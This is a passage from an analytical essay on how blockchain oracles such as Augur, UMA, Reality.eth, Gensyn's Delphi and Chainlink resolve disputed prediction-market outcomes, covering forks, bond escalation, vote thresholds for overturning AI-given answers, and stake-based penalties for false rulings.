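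In the rain market, the most anyone can gain from a false No is the $1 million that traders deposited. If abandoned tokens become worthless, all the tokens together must be worth more than $2 million to make the lie unprofitable. CoinGecko put the value of Augur's main token at about $4 million in November 2026, which would cover the rain market and almost another $1 million in side bets. But if the No tokens kept 60% of their value because many people sincerely trusted the airport gauge, the liars would lose only about $800,000, which is less than the $1 million they could gain.

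The condition is also too lenient, because it counts the losses of holders who never take part, which don't matter to an attacker. Peterson and colleagues count only what the attacker gives up. To win a fork, an attacker has to move slightly more tokens to the false version than honest holders move to the true one, and the researchers assume that honest holders might move as few as 20% of all tokens. If all the tokens together were worth $4 million, the attacker would sacrifice about $800,000 to gain $1 million. Allowing for side bets half as large as Augur's own, the researchers want REP to be worth at least 7.5 times the bets it protects, or $7.5 million for the rain market alone.

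If honest holders move more than half of all tokens to the true version, the false version cannot win, however much the attacker is willing to lose. To prevent this, an attacker would have to buy a large share of the tokens beforehand.

The economics are much worse for a system whose open bets are worth more than its token. Suppose it has $100 million in open bets and a token worth $46 million in total, as UMA's was in May 2026. Even people who owned every token would lose only $46 million if the token became worthless. They could gain far more, because whoever controls the winning version after a false fork can also settle all the other open markets. To profit, they would need to hold the shares that a false answer would make valuable. Shares in an outcome that nobody expects are cheap, though buying millions of them would raise the price. The economic soundness condition would require this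 token to be worth more than $200 million.

### Where the token's value comes from

Speculators can push a token's price to any level for a while, so Williams and Peterson ask whether fees alone could support a high enough value. If bets totalling *I* come up for settlement *n* times a year and traders pay a share *x* of each bet in fees, token holders earn *nxI* a year. Investors who want a yearly return of *Y* will pay *nxI*/*Y* for all the tokens. For that to exceed 2*I*, *x* must be greater than 2*Y*/*n*.

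The fee has to be above 5% if there is one settlement a month and investors want a 30% annual return, but just under 1% is enough if there is one a week and they want 25%. Protecting short bets that turn over quickly therefore costs much less than protecting a bet on the next election, which locks up money for years and pays one fee.

Augur adjusts its fee every week, raising it when REP is worth too little relative to the outstanding bets, but by no more than a third at a time. If the bets grew fivefold before a big match, Augur would need six weeks to raise the fee fivefold. Peterson and colleagues hope speculators would buy REP in anticipation, which would raise its price sooner.

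Side bets are harder to deal with. Another website could settle its own rain bets by copying Augur's answer without paying for it. Those bets would increase the reward for a false answer without raising the value of REP, and the site's lower fees would draw traders away from Augur. Williams and Peterson call this the parasite problem and suspect that no public oracle can solve it. Nobody can measure all the side bets, so nobody can be sure that the economic soundness condition holds.

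The claim that users will abandon the liars also has a gap, because punishing them after a false payout benefits users only through better answers in later rounds. Williams and Peterson accept that honest behaviour is therefore one of several possible equilibria. If the large exchanges listed only the false version of the token and most traders stayed with it, a trader who cared about finding buyers might stay too. The truth is again a focal point, although an attacker would have to mislead the oracle's users as well as its voters.

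### Two alternatives

Reality.eth, another oracle on Ethereum, uses rising bonds but lets an arbitrator make the final decision. Anyone can replace the current answer by posting at least double the previous bond, and each new answer restarts a countdown. From a first bond of $10, the tenth replacement would require a bond of at least $10,240. If the countdown ends, the latest answer becomes final. Before then, anyone can pay a fee to send the question to the arbitrator. Whoever asks the question chooses the arbitrator at the outset, such as a Kleros court, a committee or a company.

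This limits a rich party's advantage over a poor one, since a challenger who can't afford the next doubling can pay the arbitrator's fee instead. But someone who captures the arbitrator can win any dispute, however much the other side has staked, though traders can see who the arbitrator is before they bet. The prediction market Omen has settled bets with Reality.eth, and some organisations that govern themselves by online vote use it to confirm the result before a program moves their money.

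In 2024, Eigen Labs proposed a different kind of fork for EigenLayer, its system that lets people stake tokens to guarantee other services on Ethereum. The fork was meant to punish what the company calls intersubjective faults, which any reasonable observer can recognise but no program can prove. For example, a smart contract could not detect that an oracle had reported a dry day in Paris during heavy rain shown on television. After such a fault, someone could create a new version of the EIGEN token that left out the offenders' stake, and users would decide which version to accept.

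Augur requires every holder to choose a side. Eigen Labs separates the token that people stake from a wrapped version that others can hold and trade, so ordinary holders can wait until the dispute ends and then claim whichever staking token users have accepted. But the method suits only answers that are plainly false. Reasonable observers disagree about whether 0.2 millimetres of drizzle counts as rain, so the rain market probably wouldn't qualify. And because one token would guarantee many services, *I* would have to include everything that an attacker could take from all of them at once.

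The proposal has had little testing in practice. CoinDesk's *The Protocol* (2024) reported that the forking system was unfinished when Eigen Labs announced the EIGEN token, and the token does not appear to have forked since.

### Augur's fork in 2026

Augur attracted investors long before it attracted many bets. REP tokens were worth a total of $377.3 million around Augur's launch in July 2018, according to Fortune (2018). About a year later, Augur reported that it had settled a little over 20,000 ether in bets, and in late 2026 CoinMarketCap listed only about $1 million held in Augur's contracts.

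Augur seems to have gone eight years without a fork, and the one in 2026 was a planned test. Micah Zoltu, who had co-written the 2018 white paper, started a collection of REP in 2025 to try to trigger a fork. The Defiant reports that the Lituus Foundation, which oversees Augur's development, supported the idea of a test but would not take part. Augur's *Phase 1* describes the eight-week dispute that followed in 2026, in which REP holders staked tokens against an "attacker". Coindar's *Augur (REP) Feed* gives June 4 as the expected date of the fork, after a final bond of 275,000 REP. Augur later confirmed that the fork had begun. According to The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*, the disputed market concerned NASA's Artemis II moon mission, and holders had two months to move their REP.

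By November, the token for the Yes version had a supply of 6.5 million. Although some of those tokens were newly issued rewards, holders of well over half of the original 11 million tokens must have moved them to Yes, more than any other version can have received. Honest participation in a fork can therefore be much higher than the 20% that Peterson and colleagues assumed.

It was still a mild test of security. The organisers announced it long in advance, anyone could follow a moon mission in the news, and there was little money in Augur to steal. An attacker with $50 million at stake would choose a question whose answer was less clear and buy tokens quietly beforehand.

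Augur is planning a successor called Lituus. According to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*, Lituus would issue and auction new REP after a fork, so an attacker would have to buy control twice. This should make attacks more expensive, but the cost would still depend on the token's value, so doubling the cost of capturing a token worth $4 million would not protect $100 million in bets.

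### Delay and deep pockets

With 20 weekly rounds, a 60-day fork and the wait before the first round, a dispute under the 2018 rules could take about seven months. At 5% interest, that would cost the traders in the rain market about $29,000 in lost income. The fork also affects traders in Augur's other markets, because none of those markets can settle until it ends.

A competitor, for example, might want that disruption for its own sake. By Augur's bond formula, a person who filled every bond on both sides, starting from the minimum first stake, would lose about 37,000 REP with a 40% return, or roughly $22,000 at the November 2026 price. That is very little to pay to freeze a large prediction market for two months. REP would presumably have a higher price if Augur were large, but a fork that stopped only the disputed market would be safer.

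Rising bonds also favour people with money. In the table's example, a trader with 100 REP could not fill any bond alone after round 7. Pooling helps, and a return of 40% or 50% within a few months should attract backers for a good case. But backers have to post the bond in REP. The last bond would be worth about $167,000, while CoinGecko recorded less than $13,000 of trading in the main token in a day, so people who already own a lot of REP have an advantage. The honest side also has to raise enough REP in every round, since a false answer becomes final if it stands for a single week.

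An attacker might instead pay token holders not to dispute. Williams and Peterson calculate that this would be too expensive if enough holders could each earn the reward for a challenge. With a first stake of 1 REP and a 40% return, that reward is 0.8 REP, or about 50 cents, so paying all of the roughly 20,000 holders that CoinMarketCap lists would cost about $10,000. A larger first stake would raise that cost. In practice, the holders of Yes shares are better protection, because they could lose up to $1 million and can buy REP to dispute the answer themselves.

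### Holders who do not move

Augur's *Forking Explained* warns that holders who don't take part within 60 days will lose all their REP. The 2018 design instead gave a 5% bonus to holders who moved their REP in time and let the others move theirs later. Peterson and colleagues had rejected a penalty partly because exchanges hold tokens for their customers, and would have to pick an answer on the customers' behalf or let them lose money.

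The stricter rule makes a fork harder to capture because it gives every holder a reason to take part. It also penalises holders who miss the announcement. At least 4.4 million of the original tokens did not end up in the Yes version in 2026. Some of their owners may have chosen another answer, and others had probably lost access to their accounts years ago, but some likely didn't hear about the fork in time.

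Honest holders may also disagree. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes an Augur market on which party would control the US House of Representatives after the 2018 midterms. The Democrats won in November but did not take over until January, so people who read the question literally and people who followed its spirit could reach different answers. The dispute ended before it forced a fork, but if it had gone further, both versions might have kept loyal users and some value. That would have split Augur's community over a badly worded question, with honest people on both sides. The rain market carries the same risk, and a fork is a poor way to settle this kind of disagreement.

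### Money that exists only once

Augur can make a Yes version and a No version of REP, but it can't copy the $1 million that traders deposited in the rain market if that money is in ether or a digital dollar. Augur has to pay that money out according to whichever version received the most tokens.

If the false version wins, the liars' REP may become worthless, but they still collect the $1 million. The holders of Yes shares can move to the honest version and trade there in future, but they don't get their money back. A system could avoid this by taking bets only in its own token, which it can copy into every version. Traders would then have to hold that token instead of dollars, and its value could fall sharply in a fork.

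Other programs that rely on the answer have the same difficulty. A crop insurer whose contract reads Augur's rainfall reports can't pay a farmer's claim in one universe and refuse it in another. Someone has to decide which version the contract should follow, which gives others a reason to bribe them.

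## How large a majority should overturn the machine's answer

Forks and rising bonds make it more expensive to capture the voters. Another approach is to limit the voters' power by requiring more than a simple majority to replace the machine's answer. In its 2026 post on neutral oracles, Gensyn works out how large that majority should be. The company has a commercial interest in the answer because it runs Delphi, a prediction market that AI models settle. One of its backers is a16z crypto (The Block, *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*), which published Hall's case for AI judges.

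### Two ways to force a wrong answer

In Gensyn's design, a language model gives the first answer, and token holders can vote to overturn it. The share of the vote they need is the overturn threshold, *α*. The first answer is wrong with probability *ε*. One attacker controls a share *q* of the vote, and everyone else votes for the correct answer.

An attacker who holds a share *q* of the vote can overturn a correct first answer only if *q* is at least *α*, the threshold for overturning. To protect a wrong first answer, the attacker only has to stop the other voters from reaching that threshold. They hold 1 − *q* of the vote, which is less than *α* whenever *q* is greater than 1 − *α*. With a threshold of 80%, the attacker needs at least 80% of the vote to overturn a correct answer, but just over 20% to protect a wrong one.

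A higher threshold therefore makes one attack harder and the other easier. To balance them, Gensyn measures the ease of an attack as one minus the share of the vote it requires, and multiplies this by how often the opportunity arises. A right answer comes up with probability 1 − *ε*, and the ease of overturning it is 1 − *α*. A wrong answer comes up with probability *ε*, and the ease of protecting it is *α*. Gensyn calls the larger of the two products the vulnerability:

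max{(1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*), *εα*}

As *α* rises, the left-hand term falls and the right-hand term grows, so their maximum is lowest where they are equal. Setting (1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*) = *εα* gives *α* = 1 − *ε*, and the vulnerability is then *ε*(1 − *ε*).

The best threshold therefore equals the model's accuracy. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95%, and the vulnerability is 4.75%, compared with 47.5% under a simple majority. Kota's best panel was wrong about 17% of the time, which gives a threshold of 83% and a vulnerability of 14.1%, compared with 41.5% under a simple majority.

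### Why the first answer has to be neutral

This derivation treats *ε* as a fixed number, which is valid only if the first answer is neutral, meaning that nobody's bets affect it. Formally, given the true answer and the state of the world, knowing who holds which bets doesn't help predict the first answer. The first answer must also be informative. Gensyn's example of a neutral but uninformative source is a potato, which no trader can influence but which can't help determine whether it rained. UMA's proposers, like its bot, are not neutral because they can see the market before they answer.

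Suppose that traders control the first answer completely. If they always make it wrong, *ε* is 1 and the vulnerability is *α*. If they always leave it right, *ε* is 0 and the vulnerability is 1 − *α*. The designer has to choose *α* without knowing which they will do, so the worst case is the larger of *α* and 1 − *α*. This is smallest at a simple majority, where it is 1/2. With a 95% threshold, a trader who submitted a false answer would need only just over 5% of the vote to protect it.

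Gensyn concludes that a simple majority is the best UMA can do. But UMA uses a 65% rule, which gives the proposer's answer no advantage and can end a round without a winner. Gensyn's model leaves out rounds that end this way.

Complete control is also an extreme assumption. If traders could raise the error rate from 5% to at most 30%, the worst values of the two terms would be 0.95(1 − *α*) and 0.3*α*. These are equal at a threshold of 76%, where the vulnerability is 22.8%. The threshold should therefore be lower when traders have more influence over the first answer.

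### Different thresholds for different answers

A wrong answer helps an attacker only if the attacker has bet on it. Gensyn defines *ε*\* as the largest chance that the model's answer falls within a set of wrong answers that a single attacker could profit from. The best threshold then becomes (1 − *ε*)/(1 − *ε* + *ε*\*).

Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time in a market on which of six teams will win a tournament. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the five wrong teams, it picks each of them 1% of the time. An attacker who has to pick a team in advance faces an *ε*\* of 1%, so the threshold can rise to about 99%, and the vulnerability falls from 4.75% to 0.99%. If the model's mistakes always favour the same famous team, *ε*\* is 5%, and the threshold and vulnerability stay the same. They also stay the same in a Yes-or-No market, because it has only one wrong answer.

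Gensyn expects language models' errors to be concentrated, because the models tend to side with whichever account sounds more confident and are less reliable in some subjects, languages and periods. Kota found that accuracy was above 92% in sports and finance but below 67% in cryptocurrency and company news, however the models worked together. By Gensyn's rule, the share of the vote needed to overturn an answer should be above 92% for a sports match and below 67% for a cryptocurrency.

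The threshold can also vary from one answer to the next. If the model reports its own chance of error, *s*, and these reports are accurate, the best threshold is 1 − *s*. Kota's results suggest a threshold of about 98% when the three models were unanimous and confident, 75% when they were unanimous but less confident, and 58% when they were split. In the rain market, where the panel split two to one, 58% of the vote could overturn "No". This seems sensible, since it makes an answer easier to overturn when the models are unsure.

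The reported chance of error has to be accurate for each true answer separately, though, not just on average. Suppose a model always reports a 10% chance of error, but is wrong about 18% of the events that happened and 2% of those that did not. If the two kinds are equally common, its reports are right on average, but whenever the true answer is Yes, holders of No shares have an 18% chance of a mistake in their favour. Gensyn's formal definition includes this stricter requirement.

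### Which attackers a high threshold stops

The vulnerability is the larger of the two terms, whereas the chance of a wrong final answer would be their sum if an attacker's share of the vote were equally likely to be anything from zero to 100%. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, a 95% threshold would then give a final error rate of 9.5%, compared with 5% with no vote at all.

Few attackers could get close to 100% of the vote, so comparing thresholds for attackers of different sizes is more useful. The table uses Gensyn's assumption that everyone else votes correctly.

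| Attacker's share of the vote | Simple majority | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | Voters correct every mistake | Voters correct every mistake |
| More than 5%, less than 50% | Voters correct every mistake | Attacker can protect the model's mistakes (5% of answers) |
| More than 50%, less than 95% | Attacker can force any answer | Attacker can protect the model's mistakes (5% of answers) |
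| 95% or more | Attacker can force any answer | Attacker can force any answer |

The high threshold protects against an attacker who has a majority, but it lets much smaller attackers profit from the model's mistakes. For a token with many small holders, a simple majority would be better. The case for a high threshold is stronger at UMA, where nine wallets have cast about half of the votes, especially if their owners act together.

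If overturning an answer took 95% of the vote in UMA's token, protecting a wrong answer would be far cheaper than overturning a right one. Against 19.8 million tokens staked by honest voters, a buyer would need 376 million more to overturn a right answer, which is over four times the number in circulation. To protect a wrong answer, the buyer would need about 1.04 million, which would have cost about $530,000 at the May 2026 price, and could sell them afterwards. A minority that blocks the other side only delays the result under UMA's present rule, but under Gensyn's the first answer stands and the contract pays.

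Honest voters can also protect a wrong answer by not voting. At UMA, unvoted tokens count against every answer, so with an average turnout of 92%, a 95% threshold would usually have been out of reach even if every voter had agreed. The averages in *Increase SPAT to 65%* imply that at least six of the 13 disputes that passed on the second attempt fell short of 95%.

Gensyn's formula counts only the votes cast, which solves the problem of absent voters but not of mistaken votes. If one in ten of the other votes is wrong, an attacker needs the following shares.

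| Overturn threshold | To overturn a right answer | To protect a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.4% | More than 44.4% |
| 65% | 61.1% | More than 27.8% |
| 83% | 81.1% | More than 7.8% |
| 95% | 94.4% | No attacker needed |

With a 95% threshold, the vote cannot correct a wrong answer if one voter in ten makes an honest mistake. That many mistakes would not be surprising in a case like the rain market, where sensible people could rely on either gauge.

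### Changing the evidence instead of the model

A fixed model can satisfy Gensyn's definition of neutrality and still give the answer a trader wants. The definition takes the state of the world as given, including every news article and sensor reading. A trader who plants a false report changes the evidence the model responds to, even though the model never sees a bet. The model's answer is still formally neutral, but the error rate rises in the markets where someone has the most to gain. Gensyn lists robust data sources as a separate requirement and leaves the details to a later post. Until someone can measure how far such evidence raises the error rate, a threshold based on accuracy without planted evidence will be too high.

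The market's rules can change as well. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs the history of Polymarket's questions from blockchain records and finds 1,549 official clarifications with a known time. It links clarifications to particular oracle requests in 1,711 instances, and in 83% of these the clarification came after the request but before anyone had proposed an answer. A prompt that the operator fixes when the market opens would miss these later clarifications. If the operator can add them, whoever writes them can influence the model after traders have placed their bets.

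Gensyn's own product, Delphi, shows how hard neutrality is to achieve. A market's creator writes the prompt and chooses the model. If they choose a model that others can rerun, they also look up the evidence and paste it into the prompt by hand, according to Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works*. A rerun would not reveal whether this evidence was false. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* says that the creator keeps a position in the market, which gives them a financial stake in the answer.

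According to Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, a guide to Delphi's test version, the creator selects the outcome that the model's output indicates, and the market then pays out without a vote, so there is no overturn threshold to set. Gaspar's *Innovations in Prediction Markets* explains that creators also settle markets by hand on the live version, which opened in April 2026. If a creator misses the 24-hour deadline, traders receive the last market price for their shares. For example, if it rained but Yes shares in a market on whether it would rain were trading at 30 cents at the close, a creator who did nothing would give No holders 70 cents a share instead of nothing.

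### Publishing a model exposes its mistakes

Hall argues in a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* that an AI judge must be predictable but need not be perfect, because traders can allow for its known quirks. Hall also wants operators to publish the model and prompt in advance.

An attacker can exploit the same predictability. Gensyn defines *ε* as the chance of error given the truth and the state of the world. But a model that always gives the same output for the same input is either right or wrong on any particular body of evidence, and the 5% only describes the uncertainty of someone who has not run it. An attacker who runs the published model on 100 markets as the evidence comes in should find about five that it gets wrong. The attacker can buy shares in those wrong answers, and then needs just over 5% of the vote to keep them from being overturned. Where anyone can create a market,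 the attacker could also search for wording that leads the model to a wrong answer and open a market with it.

Other traders can run the model too. If many of them find the same mistake, they will bid up the price of the wrong answer until little profit is left. This limits what a latecomer can gain, but it doesn't help people who bet earlier on what would happen. The price also becomes a forecast of the model's output instead of the event.

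An operator could hide the prompt and publish only its fingerprint until trading closes. This would stop outsiders from rehearsing an attack, but not employees, and traders would be betting under instructions they had not read. Drawing one of several published models at random after trading closes would be better, though an attacker could still look for mistakes that all the models share. Gensyn suggests testing a model on settled questions and paying bounties to people who find its biases. This is the most promising option because it can remove mistakes instead of hiding them, if it is done before people bet.

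### Disputed answers are not typical answers

The overturn threshold matters only when somebody disputes an answer, which is rare. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes and 159,447 proposals on Polymarket, a dispute rate of about 1%. A model's accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on disputed ones.

The tests by Wen and colleagues on 259 disputed markets are more relevant. The best model disagreed with UMA in about 10% of them, and the weakest, a version of GPT-4o with web search, in 28.6%. If UMA's rulings were all correct, the best thresholds for these two models would be about 90% and 71% respectively.

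Even these figures may be too high, because people had disputed human proposers' answers, not the models'. Once a model answers first, traders will tend to challenge its wrong answers. Suppose that 50 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, and that challengers dispute 45 of those and ten of the right ones. Then 82% of the disputed answers are wrong, and Gensyn's formula gives a threshold of only 18% for them.

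That rule would work badly in practice, because attackers would start disputing correct answers and the 82% would no longer hold. Gensyn's use of the overall error rate makes sense if an attacker is ready to dispute every correct answer. The right figure is somewhere in between and depends on how many disputes come from attackers. But a 95% threshold gives no weight to the fact that a challenger was willing to risk money against the model's answer.

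### A ladder of models

Gensyn also suggests a process in which a cheap model answers first, anyone can pay to put the question to a more expensive one, and token holders vote only as a last resort. An earlier version, in Gensyn's *The Prediction Markets We Were Promised*, has no human voters. It starts with a simple script, moves to a language model if the wording is messy, and ends with a panel of models. The market's creator fixes every step in advance, including what happens if the panel cannot decide. Gensyn considers such a procedure robust if it always reaches a defined end, even when the facts are unclear.

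The ladder should save money, but the cheap model adds little to its accuracy. If both models are public and repeatable, traders can find out what the expensive one will answer before they pay to escalate. Whoever would gain from that answer will pay the fee if it is smaller than their winnings. Suppose the cheap model is wrong in ten markets out of 100 and the expensive one in five. Honest traders will escalate the cheap model's mistakes, and attackers will escalate any market that only the expensive model gets wrong. The result is five wrong answers, the same as using the expensive model from the start.

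The lower steps can still help set the threshold for the final vote. If the models agreed, overturning their answer could require a large majority. If they disagreed, neither answer would deserve much protection, so a simple majority should be enough.

### The nearest working example

No live oracle appears to protect a machine's answer this way, but some rollups do. A rollup is a separate network that processes transactions cheaply and reports the results to Ethereum, where a proof system checks them. Because the proof system may have bugs, many rollups also have a security council that can overrule it. L2BEAT, a site that tracks rollups, grades them using *The Stages Framework* (2025). To reach Stage 1, a rollup must ensure that, bugs aside, nobody can force through an invalid withdrawal without compromising at least 75% of the council.

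Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, calculates when this is better than a simple majority. He assumes each council member has an independent 10% chance of failing through error, absence or corruption. If a council of seven decides by simple majority, the system fails when at least four members fail, which has a probability of 0.27%. If a council of eight needs six votes to overrule the proof system, a wrong proof stands when at least three members fail, which has a probability of 3.8%. The council could impose a wrong result by itself only if at least six members failed, which has a probability of 0.002%.

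If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the larger majority gives an overall failure rate of about 0.19%, slightly better than the simple majority's 0.27%. If the machine is wrong 17% of the time, the larger majority's failure rate is about 0.65%, and the simple majority is clearly better. The two rules have equal failure rates when the machine is wrong about 7% of the time. Gensyn's formula, by contrast, gives a threshold of 83% when the machine is wrong 17% of the time.

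The results differ because Buterin assumes that council members fail independently, so a majority of them is rarely wrong, while Gensyn allows for a single attacker with any share of the vote. Buterin acknowledges that real council members might collude or be compromised by the same hacker. A token vote with a few very large holders is closer to Gensyn's assumption, and a panel of unconnected reviewers is closer to Buterin's.

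At Stage 2, the council can act only on a provable bug, such as two proof systems that contradict each other, and can only choose between their answers. An oracle that copied this rule would let people vote only when its models disagreed. That would be risky because language models often make the same mistake.

Buterin's suggestion for emergencies would suit an oracle better. Any council member could delay withdrawals for a week or two, while overruling the proof system would still take six votes out of eight. An oracle could likewise let a simple majority suspend a payment but require a larger majority to replace the answer. If replacing the answer took 95% of the vote and 80% in the rain market went to Yes, the contract would hold the $1 million for another tier to decide, instead of paying it to the holders of No shares.

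## A final review that can penalise voters

Holding the $1 million for another tier helps only if that tier can find that the voters were wrong. UMA has no way to find this, because the winning vote defines the correct answer and voters who opposed it are penalised. UMA and Augur instead rely on a fall in the token's price to punish a false ruling. Liu and colleagues object that the size of this fall is unrelated to how much the dishonest voters gained from a particular market, and that it does not compensate the traders they cheated.

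As a last resort, Augur splits its token. Liu and colleagues instead propose a trusted reviewer who can take the stake of voters who backed a false answer and use it to compensate the losing traders.

### From challenge to penalty

The process starts as it does in UMA, with a bonded answer that becomes final if nobody challenges it. The protocol groups challenged markets into batches. For each market, it uses the open interest (the total value of outstanding bets) to estimate the most anyone could gain from a false ruling. It then calculates how much stake must back the vote and announces a reward for voting. Voters state how much stake they will commit, and the vote goes ahead only if they commit enough.

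The market pays out as soon as the result is certain, but the stake behind the winning answer stays locked for a review period. Liu and colleagues set this period at 48 hours in their simulation. During that time, anyone can post a bond and escalate the ruling to the reviewer. If the reviewer finds the ruling objectively wrong, the voters who backed it lose their stake and reward.

The ruling itself stands. After a false No ruling in the rain market, holders of No shares would keep the $1 million, and holders of Yes shares would be compensated from the voters' stake.

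### How much stake a vote needs

Let *π* be the most that anyone could gain from a false ruling, and *α* the share of the committed stake that an attacker needs to decide the vote. The total stake committed to the market, *W*, must satisfy

*W* ≥ *π*/*α*

An attacker has to vote with at least *αW* to force a false answer, and under this condition *αW* is at least *π*. The reviewer can therefore take at least as much as the attacker gained. Under a simple majority, the rain market needs $1 million ÷ 0.5, or $2 million, in voting stake. That is about 3.9 million UMA tokens at the May 2026 price, or a fifth of all the tokens staked. An attacker who forced a false No would lose at least $1 million and gain at most $1 million, and the lost stake would be enough to repay the holders of Yes shares.

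UMA's 65% rule would lower the requirement to about $1.54 million, because an attacker would have to risk a larger share of the stake. (The formula covers only false rulings, not the blocking of true ones.)

This condition requires an honest reviewer but not honest voters. Even if one attacker supplied all $2 million, a false ruling would cost them at least $1 million.

Voters can use the same stake to back several votes at once but can lose it only once. Suppose that $2 million of stake backs two markets of $1 million each. Voters with half the stake could force false answers in both, gain $2 million and lose $1 million. The protocol therefore divides each market's requirement among its voters in proportion to their votes, and no voter's combined share across the batch may exceed their stake. The two markets in this example would need $4 million of stake between them. Liu and colleagues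 prove that if a batch passes both tests, no coalition can profit from attacking any combination of its markets.

The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of *π*. Open interest leaves out side bets on other sites, and an extra $500,000 in such bets would raise the rain market's requirement to $3 million. Open interest can also grow during the vote because trading on Polymarket continues. An operator could stop issuing new shares once voters have committed their stake, or add a margin to the estimate.

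### Getting voters to turn up

People who own stake may not want to vote. Reading the evidence takes the same effort whether a voter has 1,000 tokens or a million, so small holders may not bother. UMA penalises missed votes, but the penalty is the same for easy and hard questions.

Liu and colleagues compare paying voters a fixed rate per dollar of stake with dividing a fixed pool among them in proportion to their stake. In their example, a market needs only $10 of stake. One voter has $100 and would spend $0.90 on checking, and another has $1,000 and would spend $5. The lowest fixed rate that attracts either of them is half a cent per dollar, which brings in the larger voter at a cost of $5. A $1 pool is enough to attract the smaller voter, and the larger one stays away because they would earn at most 91 cents by joining.

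To set the pool for a single market, the protocol ranks voters by checking cost per dollar of stake. It adds each voter in turn if their share of the pool would cover their cost, and then looks for the smallest pool that attracts enough stake. Suppose two voters, with stakes of $1.5 million and $800,000, could back the rain market and would each spend $4 on checking. The smaller voter would get about 35% of the pool, so a pool of $11.50 would attract both. This method doesn't always find the cheapest arrangement, but an exact search quickly becomes impractical as the number of voters grows.

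For each batch, the protocol relies on the largest voters, adding more until their combined stake covers every market. It sets rewards high enough to cover these voters' checking costs even if everyone else joins and reduces their share.

### What the simulation found

Liu and colleagues tested the rewards on 3,029 Polymarket markets that people had challenged before June 2026. They used a 65% threshold and the stakes UMA's voters held at the time. Voting records do not include the cost of checking, so they drew each voter's cost at random around an average of $0.20 for checking with the help of AI, or $1 or $4 for checking by hand.

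| Average checking cost | Enough for 99% of single markets | Enough for 95% of batches | Enough for 99% of batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | About $20 | $22 | $200 |
| $1 | About $120 | $109 | $1,002 |
| $4 | About $480 | $435 | $4,009 |

The single-market figures are calculated as if each market had a separate vote. The batch figures are totals for all the markets in a batch, grouped by UMA's actual voting rounds, so they are closer to what an operator would pay.

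Liu and colleagues point out that one forfeited $750 bond would cover the reward for 99% of single markets even at the highest checking cost. But UMA already gives half of that bond to the successful challenger, leaving $375, which would not always be enough.

The rewards are low partly because one or a few large holders can often supply all the stake a market needs. This makes the vote cheap, but it can leave the decision to a single voter. The threat of losing their stake may keep that voter honest, but there is nobody else to catch their mistakes.

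In the model, anyone who pays to check an answer learns the right one, so there are no honest mistakes. In the example above, the voter with $1.5 million receives $7.50 and makes $3.50 after costs. Even a one in 400,000 chance of losing the whole stake, through their own mistake or the reviewer's, would make voting unprofitable on average. The model also omits the cost of locking up the stake. At 5% interest, two days would cost this voter about $410, though someone who planned to stay staked anyway would lose little. Real rewards would probably have to be much higher than the simulated ones. A smaller penalty for honest mistakes would help, but the reviewer would have to tell them apart from lies.

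### Markets too large for a vote

The simulation excluded 24 of the 3,029 markets because the voters' combined stake would have been too small. UMA's token holders had voted on these markets anyway. Liu and colleagues estimate that a false ruling in any of them would have been worth more than the stake needed to control the vote.

If a market is short of stake only because earlier votes have locked up tokens, it waits for a later round. If it needs more stake than exists, it goes straight to the reviewer. These markets are less than 1% of the total, but they have the most money at risk relative to the stake. In May 2026, UMA's 19.8 million staked tokens were worth about $10.1 million, so under the 65% rule the reviewer alone would have decided disputes in any market with more than about $6.6 million in open interest.

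A longer review period would make the shortage worse. With a simple majority, each market the size of the rain market would tie up about a fifth of UMA's stake, so only five could be under review at once. But a short period risks missing evidence that arrives late, as it did after the temperature spikes in Paris.

### If the reviewer fails

The proof assumes that someone escalates every manipulated ruling in time and that the reviewer penalises the right voters. If this happens only with probability *d*, the expected penalty shrinks and the requirement becomes *W* ≥ *π*/(*αd*). If the reviewer caught only half of the manipulated rulings, the rain market's requirement would double to $4 million.

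The assumption is weakest in ambiguous markets. Liu and colleagues accept that their guarantee does not cover these, because voters cannot deserve a penalty for missing the right answer if there isn't one. They mention the disputes over Zelensky's suit and Strategy's bitcoin sale, and recommend clearer rules. The rain market has the same problem, and a fair reviewer would take stake from neither side. Holders of No shares could therefore buy the vote without risking a penalty, however much stake backed it, so attackers would look for markets like this.

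A corrupt reviewer would be worse. The reviewer cannot change the ruling, but it can still move a lot of money. Suppose it rained heavily in Paris, the voters correctly chose Yes, and the holders of No shares bribed the reviewer to declare the ruling false. The honest voters could lose $2 million, and the bribers would collect compensation as the supposed victims. Bribing the reviewer could therefore earn as much as bribing the voters. Voters who had lied would also have reason to bribe the reviewer to clear them.

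Since the reviewer needs to be this trustworthy anyway, it may be better to hold the payout until the review period ends and let the reviewer correct it. Holding the rain market's $1 million for 48 hours would cost traders about $270 at 5% interest. Liu and colleagues' design instead repays the losing traders from slashed tokens, whose value would probably fall after a false ruling. If the price dropped by 30%, stake that had been worth $1 million would repay only $700,000.

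### Chainlink's plan

Chainlink's 2021 white paper for Chainlink 2.0 describes a similar second tier. Separate operators run the computers, or nodes, that report to the oracle, and each node puts up a deposit. The majority's report normally stands, but any node can alert the second tier if the report appears wrong. If the second tier agrees, the nodes that reported falsely lose their deposits. Otherwise, the node that raised the alert loses a separate deposit.

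The nodes take turns in a random order, and the first to raise a correct alert collects all the lost deposits. This makes bribery expensive. Suppose 100 nodes have each deposited $20,000. If a majority lies, a node that reports it earns just over $1 million. A briber therefore has to offer every node more than that to stay quiet, or about $100 million in total, even though the deposits add up to only $2 million. If the nodes shared the reward, each could expect only about $20,000, and a bribe slightly above that amount would be enough.

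This calculation holds only if the nodes have different owners. Someone who controlled all 100 would have nobody to bribe and would risk only the $2 million. The calculation would be hard to apply to a token vote like UMA's, where one person can vote from many accounts.

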